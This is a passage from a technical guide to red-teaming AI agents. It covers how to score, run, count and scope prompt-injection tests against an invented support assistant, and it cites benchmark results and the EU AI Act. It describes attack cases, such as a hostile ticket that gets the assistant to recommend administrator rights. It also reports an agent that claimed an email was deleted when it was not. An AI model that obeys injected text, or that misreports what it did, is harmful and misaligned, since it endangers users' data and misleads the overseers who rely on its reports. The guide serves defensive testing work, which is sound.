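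CVSS also assumes that harm can be described as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in some component. A summary that leads an engineer to the wrong decision is harder to describe this way than a stolen record, because the loss depends on what the engineer does next. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call severity scoring "particularly unresolved" for this reason. They suggest a useful method would also consider how reliably the attack works, how much authority the AI component has, whether its actions can be undone and whether a person or another control could stop it.

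Drafts of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) combine a CVSS score with ratings for traits that can make an agent more dangerous, such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and non-determinism. The same software flaw can therefore score higher in an agent that acts alone than in a chatbot that only answers questions. But these traits belong to the agent, so two attacks on the support assistant would get the same adjustment even if one worked almost every time and the other almost never. Testers who use AIVSS still have to report each attack's success rate.

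The CVE Program, by contrast, gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities shared identifiers, so that vendors and customers can tell that they are discussing the same flaw. It uses the same system for flaws in AI products. GCVE (2026), a public database of such records, lists CVE-2026-26133 as "AI command injection" in M365 Copilot. Microsoft assigned the identifier and filed the flaw under the general category for command injection. An identifier is most useful when many customers share a product. If the support assistant's weakness is in instructions the company wrote for itself, no other customer has anything to patch, and the finding would normally stay in the company's own records.

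These records already separate some questions. For CVE-2026-26133, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, judged that attackers could not automate the attack and rated its technical impact as partial. For the Copilot flaw that scored 7.1, STAR Labs also gives an estimated chance of about 0.4% that someone will exploit it within 30 days. This estimate does not measure how often an attempt works.

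Testers should report impact and success rate separately. A single score can hide the difference between a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster, which call for different repairs. Cutting the service account's permissions limits the damage from every attack that uses it, while changing the assistant's instructions may only make one attack succeed less often. An attacker can also raise the chance of success more easily than the impact, by finding a better wording or trying again. If each ticket has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who files 100 of them has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

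A single condition can change the label Microsoft gives a flaw. STAR Labs' *Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes another information leak, which needed no user action and scored 7.5. The two flaws are only 0.4 points apart and both are High under CVSS, but Microsoft followed its published rule and rated the one that needed user action Important and the other Critical. An owner who sees only the label cannot tell that one click made the difference, so the report should also state the conditions.

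### What the report should contain

Allahbakhsh and colleagues list the minimum information to record for each finding, from the threat model to the recommended repair. The table below adapts this list to the support assistant and adds a field for what the testers did not show. All the results are invented.

| Field | Entry for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider who can file tickets and has no employee account, stolen password, or access to the chat or knowledge base |
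| Objective | The summary must not recommend new access rights merely because a ticket asks for them |
| Point of influence | The free-text field in the ticket form |
| Attack | A report of a failing export, with a paragraph claiming that the known fix is to give the reporter's account administrator rights. The testers tried four wordings and attached the full text of each |
| Observed behaviour | The assistant told engineers in the chat to grant the rights |
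| Violation | No knowledge-base article or customer record supported the recommendation, which came only from the attacker's paragraph |
| Success rate | 9 of 50 trials with the first wording, 1 of 50 with the second, and none of 50 with each of the others |
| Comparison | None of 50 trials with the hostile paragraph removed |
| Test conditions | Dates, model version, temperature, instructions, tool permissions, and the saved state of the knowledge base and memory. Complete logs attached |
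| Impact | If an engineer complies, the attacker can read and alter every customer's data. The company can withdraw the rights but cannot recover copied data |
| Not shown | Whether an engineer would comply. The assistant posted to a test channel that no engineer used |
| Result | Confirmed violation of the objective. The testers did not demonstrate privileged control |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 8.1 with low complexity or 6.8 with high complexity, assuming an engineer complies |
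| Repair | Have separate software block recommendations about access rights in summaries, and require engineers to verify such requests through the normal approval process. Then repeat all the trials |

The comparison trials show whether the hostile paragraph affects the assistant's recommendations. If the assistant had recommended administrator rights just as often without it, the company would have a faulty assistant but no evidence of an attack. The table lists each wording separately because the rate is 18% for the first wording but averages only 5% over all four.

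The company can use the entry under "Not shown" to decide what to examine next. It could ask engineers to handle a mixture of genuine and hostile summaries on a copy of the system and see whether they check each request before granting any rights. If the normal approval process stops every hostile request, the attack produces only a misleading message. If an engineer approves even one, the testers have shown how someone who can only file a ticket could become an administrator.

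## How many trials a finding needs

In the invented report entry for the support assistant, one wording of the hostile ticket succeeded in 9 of 50 trials, another in 1 of 50, and two others never did. Whether 50 trials are enough depends on what the testers want to claim. One well-documented success can show that an attacker is able to extract another customer's record. To claim that an attack works about a fifth of the time, or that a repair has stopped it, the testers need many more trials. Short formulas give the number if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of success in the next.

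### Defining a trial

A trial is one complete run of an attack against the system from a fixed starting state. The starting state includes all the test conditions in the report entry and the test customers' records. Unless the testers restore it before every trial, a hostile ticket from trial 7 might still be in the assistant's memory during trial 8, and the assistant would face two attacks at once. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack reached its stated goal.

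Before the first trial, the testers write down the success condition, for example "The summary tells engineers to give the reporter's account administrator rights". They also need to decide when a trial ends, for example when the assistant posts its summary or after ten minutes, and which interrupted trials count. If the testers' own equipment crashes, they should discard the trial and run it again. If the company's spam filter rejects the ticket, the attack has failed and the trial counts. Leaving such trials out would make the attack look more successful than it is.

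The success rate can differ several-fold depending on what counts as a trial. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) analyses a public contest in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read without telling the user. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. The paper uses attempts, which better reflect an attacker's work, but this counts any success that nobody submitted as a failure.

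### The chance of success over many attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a 1% attack and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366, or about 63%.

The same formula gives the number of trials a test needs. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, testers need enough trials, *n*, to bring (1 − *p*)^*n* down to 0.05 or less. The smallest such *n* is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

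| True success rate | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When an attack has a low success rate, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once is about three divided by that rate. Fifty trials per wording would almost certainly reveal an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, but would reveal one that succeeds 1% of the time only about 40% of the time.

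### Estimating the rate from the results

Suppose an attack never succeeds in 60 trials. The highest rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which 60 failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

If an attack's true success rate were above 4.9%, 60 trials would all fail less than one time in twenty. Testers who see no success in 60 trials can therefore report that result and an upper limit of 4.9% on the rate under the tested conditions. The evidence does not support a claim that the attack does not work.

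When some trials succeed, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With *s* for the observed share of successes, *n* for the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the range are:

[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For three successes in ten trials, this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, which puts the attack's success rate between about 11% and 60%. Thirty successes in 100 trials narrow the range to about 22% to 40%. For 60 trials with no successes, a Wilson calculator gives an upper limit of 6.0% instead of 4.9%, mainly because it splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends of the range.

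In the invented entry, the first wording succeeded in 9 of 50 trials, which gives a range of 10% to 31% for its true success rate. The second wording succeeded once, which gives a range of 0.4% to 10.5%. The upper limit for the two wordings that never succeeded is 5.8%, so the testers can't claim that the second wording is better than either of them.

The assistant never recommended administrator rights in the 50 comparison trials without the hostile paragraph. With the first wording of the paragraph, it did so in nine of 50 trials. If the paragraph made no difference, the chance that all nine would fall in the trials that included it would be about 1 in 760. For the second wording, which succeeded once, the same chance is 1 in 2, so the assistant may occasionally make that recommendation even without the paragraph. A leaked record rarely needs this comparison, because testers can see in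 the logs that the assistant opened it at the attacker's request.

Testers should also fix the number of trials in advance. If they stop at the first success and divide one by the number of trials, they will report a rate of about 26%, on average, for an attack that works 10% of the time.

Choosing the best of many wordings has a similar effect. Suppose 20 wordings each work 10% of the time and the testers try each one ten times. There is a 77% chance that at least one wording will succeed three or more times and so appear to work at least 30% of the time. The testers can use short runs to choose a wording, but they need fresh trials to measure its success rate. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks and found that many did not work reliably even against the same model.

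### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a hijack of a victim's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't specify a number of trials or explain the 50% threshold. Ten trials often give the wrong answer. An attack that works half the time will get fewer than five successes in 38% of ten-trial tests, and one that works 30% of the time will get five or more in 15% of them. A researcher with three successes in ten can't tell whether the attack qualifies, because the 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%. The researcher would need 9 successes in 10 trials, or 60 in 100, to put the whole interval above 50%.

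A high threshold does save a lot of work, because someone at the vendor has to confirm each report. An attack that succeeds 50% of the time will almost always work at least once in five trials, but one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 299 trials for a similar chance. A public programme may receive many reports, including mistaken ones, and its staff can't run hundreds of trials for each.

The threshold also makes repairs easier to verify. If a repair has no effect on an attack that succeeds 50% of the time, the chance of the attack failing five times in a row afterward is only about 3%. Partial improvements are harder to confirm. The vendor needs about 58 trials before the repair and 58 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 25%, using a standard statistical test at the 5% level. To detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%, it needs about 4,700 trials before and 4,700 after.

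But attackers can easily repeat an attack that rarely works. Someone who files 69 tickets, each with a 1% chance of success, has an even chance of succeeding at least once. If OpenAI counted each batch of 69 as one attempt, the same attack would meet the rule. The attacker may not even need to repeat the attack. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works 1% of the time, it will compromise about 100 of them.

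Anthropic also notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, so a low success rate gives some protection where somebody is watching. But if the company's ticket form lets one person file 100 tickets a day and nobody looks for repeated attacks, an attack that works 1% of the time will probably succeed on the first day.

OpenAI's rule is a reasonable way to decide which public reports deserve a reward. OpenAI may still pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. A commissioned assessment doesn't have to manage so many reports, so its testers should report rare successes too, along with the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make.

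### When the formulas mislead

The calculations so far treat every trial as a separate draw with the same chance of success. Exact repeats of one fixed run break this condition completely. Testing a few wordings many times breaks it partly, because results for the same wording tend to be alike. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for grouped data like this:

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

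Here *m* is the number of trials per wording, and *r* measures how alike the results for one wording are, from 0 (no more alike than any other results) to 1 (always the same). If testers run six wordings ten times each, *r* is 0.5, and they also want to draw a conclusion about other wordings, their 60 trials count as only about 11 independent trials. The upper limit after a clean run is then about 24%, compared with 4.9% for 60 independent trials.

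An average over easy and hard scenarios can mislead, just as an average over wordings can. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average rate is 5%, which the formula converts to a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The actual chance is 88% in the first scenario and zero in the second, an average of 44%. Whenever rates differ between scenarios, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates the average chance of success over repeated attempts. But it can badly underestimate the chance for an attacker who knows which scenario is easy.

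Published results show the same pattern. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, reports tests by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The researchers used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters malicious instructions while doing an ordinary job. They tried five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

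Anthropic's card gives results for a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a later contest by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest described above. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test. VentureBeat gives figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The last column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

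| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
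| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | Nearly 100% |

The measured figure is below the prediction in every row, and the gap is widest where the number of attempts is large. Some combinations of attack and scenario evidently fail almost every time, however often they are repeated. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models, and rounding makes the predictions for the lowest rates approximate.

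Anthropic's card shows how results varied across scenarios by reporting both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In a test of computer use, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, an overall rate of 0.54%. All the successes came from a single scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. A company whose agent does work similar to that scenario should plan for the 7.5% rate.

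In another configuration, Anthropic switched on an extra safeguard and the success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%. The difference was one success, which Anthropic rightly calls noise.

Averages also hide differences in harm. Across NIST's five tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. Stealing a user's files succeeded far less often than that, but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email. The script task, which made the agent download and run a malicious program, succeeded often and would also do serious damage. Testers should therefore report each scenario separately, as they do each wording.

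Mistakes in scoring can matter as much as chance. Testers who run hundreds of trials usually have a program or another language model judge the results. If the judge wrongly reports success in 2% of failed trials, 500 trials of an attack that never works will produce about ten false hits. If the attack really works 1% of the time and the judge catches every success, the report will contain about 15 hits, of which ten are false. Testers who know both error rates can correct the total:

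true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

With a reported success rate of 3%, a false-positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%, the true success rate is about 1.1%. If the false-positive rate is actually 3%, the estimate falls to zero, so when successes are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the corrected estimate.

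Reading every reported success by hand is safer, and with only 15 it takes little time. Missed successes are harder to find. If the testers read 60 of the 485 trials that the judge scored as failures and find no mistakes, up to 4.9% of the 485, or about 24 trials, could still be missed successes. Where possible, a fixed check is better, such as searching the logs for any attempt to open another customer's record.

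Dziemian and colleagues used both a program and a language model to judge attacks in most of their scenarios. The program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and the language model scored from 0 to 10 how well the agent's reply met conditions such as hiding the attack. An attack had to score above 7 on every condition. The organisers took this threshold from earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold might have changed the success rates.

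### How much effort the attackers made

Repeating an attack does not show how often a better one would succeed. When NIST's researchers ran AgentDojo's existing attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. They then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for that model. The team developed these attacks on a random selection of tasks in one simulated workplace and measured them on other tasks there, so that they could not tailor the attacks to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

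Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in research on defences. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also checked every success by hand to rule out attacks that had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that these defences can fail but not how hard it would be for a typical criminal to break them.

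In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, repeated attempts succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

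These rates come from a mix of beginners and experts, who chose their own targets. A few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes, and one expert may do much better than the average. The contest also gave participants advantages that a real attacker would usually lack, including the agent's previous conversation and the exact action they had to cause. But they had to succeed with a single message and could not reply to the agent.

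Developers now often include tests of this kind in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0% for that model, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it included.

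Such figures still depend on how well the attacks fit the model. In Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker learned from earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. The rate for Opus 5 may be lower partly because nobody had tuned the attacks to it. In the computer-use tests, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases, which makes the low rates there more convincing.

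The choice of test can also change how models compare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers address GPT-5.6 directly, and higher ones when the attack arrives through tools and outside content. A company choosing a model for the support assistant should give more weight to the results for attacks through tools and outside content, since the assistant reads tickets written by strangers.

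Published rates can't replace tests of the company's own system, because its instructions, tools and safeguards differ from those in the card. In the coding tests, the attacker succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios, and one extra safeguard reduced that to 4. A low success rate can mean that the system is strong or that the attacks were weak. So that readers can judge which, testers should report the hours they spent writing attacks, whether they could see the assistant's responses, and whether they adapted their attacks to its defences.

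### Testing again after a fix

Suppose a hostile ticket makes the support assistant reveal another customer's record in 12 of 60 trials. The company rewrites the assistant's instructions, and the testers repeat the attack from the same starting state. This time it succeeds in none of 60 trials.

The drop in this attack's success rate is very unlikely to be luck. If the new instructions had no effect, the chance that all 12 successes would fall in the first 60 of the 120 trials would be about 1 in 7,500. The original rate was probably between 12% and 32%, and the new rate has an upper limit of 4.9%.

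The new instructions may not have caused the change in results, because the provider could have updated the model between the two tests. To check, the testers can run the old instructions again on the same day as the new ones, ideally alternating between them. They should also file ordinary tickets, because an assistant that no longer looks up any customer records would pass the security test without being able to do its job.

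A clean run also doesn't mean that the attack is now harmless. If the true success rate were 4.9%, an attacker who filed 100 tickets would still have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 10%, testers would have to show that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which would take roughly 2,850 trials without a single success. Those trials would cover only the old wording of the attack, so the testers also need time to try new attacks on the repaired system, knowing what has changed.

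The company can avoid most of this work by having the customer-records system release only the record of the customer who filed the ticket. The testers can check a fixed rule like that directly, without hundreds of trials.

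## What to put inside the scope

Testers cannot confirm that the customer-records system releases only the right record unless the company lets them log in to it. A company that orders a test of "the AI assistant" may leave the records system out of scope because it is older than the assistant and belongs to another department.

### Six decisions in order

Such gaps are less likely if the company and the testers settle the scope in a fixed order:

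1. They write the objectives, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues advise.
2. They name the attackers and state what access each one starts with. An outsider who files tickets and an employee who edits the knowledge base need different tests.
3. They list the components that lie between each attacker and each objective.
4. They agree on the permitted depth: how far testers may go once an attack works, how much they may see of the assistant's instructions and settings, and how long they may keep up a conversation with it.
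5. They write down each exclusion, with the reason for it and what will remain unknown as a result.
6. They set the hours and the number of trials.

The length of test conversations is easy to overlook when setting the scope. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models with single prompts and with longer exchanges, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. If customers can reply to their own tickets, a test that allows one message per ticket may miss attacks that build up over several replies.

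The budget comes last because the earlier answers determine it. Three objectives, with eight wordings each and 60 trials per wording, require 1,440 trials. At two minutes each, they take 48 hours of machine time, which costs little compared with paying people to write the attacks and read the results. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an automated tester that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model, covering 68 goals, in about three hours. That is only about ten attacks per goal, and a comprehensive assessment with the same tool takes closer to days than hours.

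If the company has a fixed budget, it should drop an objective or an attacker and say so in the scope, because it would learn very little from running five trials of everything.

### The components, and what an assessment misses without them

| Component | In the support assistant | What an assessment misses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads each ticket | How often it follows a stranger's instructions |
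| System instructions | The company's standing text for the assistant | Rules that exist only as a request to the model, and secrets that somebody put in the text |
| Harness | The software that assembles the context and runs tool calls | Forbidden calls that it fails to block |
| Retrieval data | The knowledge base | Hostile text in articles, and articles that the user has no right to see |
| Memory | Notes saved from earlier tickets | An attack in one ticket that takes effect during a later one |
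| Tools | Record lookup, diagnostic scripts, posting to the chat | Misuse of a legitimate function, and hostile text in a tool's reply or description |
| Identities and credentials | The service account and its password | Powers that the assistant never needed, and passwords that a script can read |
| Network | The container and everything it can contact | Ways to send stolen data out, and ordinary flaws in servers |
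| People and programs that act on the output | The engineers and the software that displays the chat | Harm that follows when they trust a false or hostile summary |

The system instructions matter most when they are the only safeguard. Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us* describes an assessment in which testers with ordinary chat access took full control of the environment behind a consumer assistant and removed its guardrails, which consisted of prompts. The firm behind the test sells such assessments, but it is easy to check for the weakness by testing whether the agent can edit the file that contains its own rules.

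For retrieval data, OWASP AI Exchange recommends two tests. In the first, testers log in to the search index as different users and check whether it returns documents those users are not allowed to read. If it does, the system has failed, even if the model does not use them. In the second, testers plant text in a document and let the company's normal process add it to the index, instead of pasting the text into the prompt. That test could matter a great deal for the support assistant, because if the company turns solved tickets into knowledge-base articles, anyone who can file a ticket can also write to the knowledge base.

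A tool can carry hostile text in its replies or in its description, the passage that tells the model what the tool does. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with the same attack in each position. Gemini-3-Flash complied 8.8% of the time when the text was in a reply and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for replies and 6.8% for descriptions. Most models varied much less, and testing replies alone understated the higher of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. But a company can't know in advance whether its model will be one of the exceptions.

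Conventional flaws belong in the scope too. According to Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026), an autonomous agent compromised McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours in February 2026 and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. It used SQL injection, a decades-old technique in which the attacker enters database commands into an input field. A test that used only hostile prompts would have missed the flaw.

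### Testing a model without its harness

TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes in detail a study of harnesses that Lasso Security published in summer 2026. Lasso is a vendor with a commercial interest in showing that companies need to check more than the model. It built an attacking agent and ran it with the same instructions and targets on two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each of five models attempted 20 missions five times on each harness, for a total of 1,000 runs against simulated applications.

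*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that two harnesses, deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK, performed almost equally well on average. With Kimi K2.6, however, the attacker succeeded 22 times on deepagents (roughly 24%) and once on the Claude Agent SDK (roughly 1%). With Claude Sonnet 5, there was almost no difference between the harnesses.

The Kimi result mostly reflects a compatibility problem. The Claude Agent SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so Lasso had to translate messages for other companies' models, and Kimi's attacks ended after an average of one turn instead of 14. A result for GPT-5.4 is more relevant to security. On four missions, a content filter blocked about 20 attacks from deepagents, nearly every run, but none from the other harness. The harnesses had formatted the same prompts differently.

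Lasso changed the attacker's harness, though, and a company needs to know about the target's. The study directly shows only that testers should record which harness they attack with. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the target's harness, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a personal assistant on three. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases on one harness and 48.6% on another, but with 120 cases per harness, that gap could be chance.

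*EvoSafeHarness* (Xiao, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a harness built for security. An automated search wrote rules and code to surround an unchanged model, and the average attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 45.6% to 10.0%. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell, by 3.3 percentage points. Test results for a bare model may therefore overstate the risk of a well-protected assistant, or understate the risk of one whose harness runs whatever the model requests.

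### Estimating the effort

Include Security sets the hours for an assessment using the rule of thumb that a user can access anything the model can. Its assessors ask what the model is for and which data and functions it can therefore access, and they allow more hours when that access is broader.

The assessors also trace where the model's output goes. If a web page displays it without sanitizing it, an attacker may be able to run a script in the reader's browser. Include Security warns that too few hours leave cases untested and too many bring diminishing returns, but it doesn't assign hours to particular functions. Its method can therefore show which of two applications needs more testing, but not how much either needs.

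OWASP AI Exchange describes an eight-step testing process that begins with setting objectives and scope. The remaining steps are to understand the system, identify threats, design attack scenarios, run the tests, assess the risks, plan repairs and test again. For agents, it divides penetration testing into four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. Assessors set minimum coverage in advance, including how deeply they will test each layer and with how many attacks.

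A separate OWASP publication, the AI Testing Guide, also has four layers, but they are application, model, data and infrastructure. In *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, Srivastava dates version 1.0 to November 2025.

These approaches would produce different scopes for the same assistant. Include Security excludes attacks through training data, whereas the AI Testing Guide has layers for both the model and its data. A company that trains or adjusts its own model should follow the guide on this point, but one that only rents a model has no training data to examine. The AI Exchange's scheme has a separate layer for communication between agents, which the AI Testing Guide lacks. That layer matters little for a single assistant but is important for a group of agents that delegate work to each other.

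Include Security would also cut the hours for a model with little access, while the AI Exchange would still ask testers what they covered in each layer. The second approach is safer for an assistant whose readers have more access than it does. Suppose the support assistant could only read tickets and post summaries. The engineers who read those summaries can grant administrator rights, and a summary could persuade them to do it. Include Security tells developers to distrust a model's output, but its examples involve browsers and command lines rather than engineers acting on what they read.

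OWASP AI Exchange classifies gaps in coverage as findings. The report should include them, but a separate list is clearer because an untested layer is not evidence of a weakness. The two methods work well together if the company uses OWASP's layers to check for omissions and Include Security's questions to divide the testing hours.

### A model that another company hosts

If the company rents its model from a provider, testers can't inspect the weights or the training, and attacking the provider's servers would need the provider's consent. The model's behaviour inside the assistant still belongs in the scope. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, and to send attacks through the filters the live system uses.

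The company can't repair the model, but it can act on the results by removing a tool or adding a fixed check. It should also look at what it sends to the provider. In the practitioner's guide *AI pentest scoping playbook*, Devansh warns against assuming that a hosted model makes the whole application secure, because the company may be putting personal data in prompts or running the model's output without checking it. A fault hidden in the provider's training process remains unknown, and the company should state this in the scope.

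### A tool server that a third party runs

Suppose the company lets the assistant look up deliveries through a courier's tool server. Testers are not allowed to attack the courier, but they can build an imitation of its server and connect a copy of the assistant to it. In some trials the imitation puts hostile text in its replies, and in others it puts the text in its tool descriptions, because Sakib and colleagues found that an attack's success in one position did not predict its success in the other.

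OWASP AI Exchange also suggests sending forged tool calls to the software that checks permissions, without involving the model. If that software rejects every forbidden call, the company has some protection even when the courier's server is hostile. These tests don't show how easily an intruder could take over the real server. The company has to rely on the courier's own assessments for that, or work out what it would lose if the server were compromised.

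### Staff who follow the agent's summary

Scopes often exclude social engineering (deceiving people), and Devansh's template lists it as a possible exclusion. A blanket ban could also rule out testing whether a hostile ticket can skew the support assistant's summary, because a skewed summary deceives the engineer who reads it. The scope should instead forbid testers from contacting staff directly but include what the assistant tells staff.

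At a minimum, testers compare each of the agent's summaries with what happened in the system. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes a two-week study in which a researcher pressed an agent to delete an email, but the agent lacked the right tool. It reset its own mail program and reported the problem solved, while the email stayed in the online inbox.

Only an exercise with engineers can show whether they would act on a false summary, and the company should get their agreement in advance. OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgency, confusion or a long run of approval requests leads a reviewer to approve bad actions. If the company can't arrange an exercise, the scope should list the engineers' decisions as an exclusion.

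### The case for a narrow scope

A narrow scope costs less and allows more depth. If all of the 1,440 trials tested one kind of attack and none succeeded, the upper limit on its success rate would be about 0.2%. If they were split evenly over nine components, each would get 160 trials, and the upper limit for a component with no successful attacks would be 1.9%. Specialists also tend to find more in a part of the system they know well, and a failure is easier to trace to its cause when only one thing has changed.

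Narrow tests are also easier to compare. A buyer choosing between models needs results from the same attacks under the same conditions. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants broke every model but broke some far more often than others, and NIST points out that buyers can use that difference. A test of one company's whole system can't provide this comparison, because no other company has the same system.

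These are good reasons to run a narrow test when choosing a model or confirming a repair. But the comparison may hold only under the test's conditions. When Sakib and colleagues moved their attack from tool replies to tool descriptions, 35 of the 78 pairs of models changed order. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore asks for security claims to include the model and harness versions, the permissions and the exact trust boundary (the line between what the system trusts and what it doesn't).

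Including every component need not make testing too shallow, because most don't need an equal share of the trials. For example, a tester can check in an afternoon whether the service account can grant administrator rights, usually with one attempt. When assessing a deployed system, it is better to save money by covering fewer attackers and objectives than by leaving out components. An attacker who can only file tickets may still need several components to reach the customer records, and an assessment that omits one of them can't show whether the others matter.

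### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some companies will also have a legal duty to protect the whole system. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protections must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause model errors, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

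These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The original general application date was 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in products under EU safety legislation.

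Article 15's requirements apply to the system, so a test of the model alone would be weak evidence of compliance. The article does not prescribe a penetration test or a list of components. The support assistant is probably not high-risk, because answering ordinary support tickets is not among the uses the Act lists. That could change if the company adapted it to rank job applicants.

### A one-page scope for the support assistant

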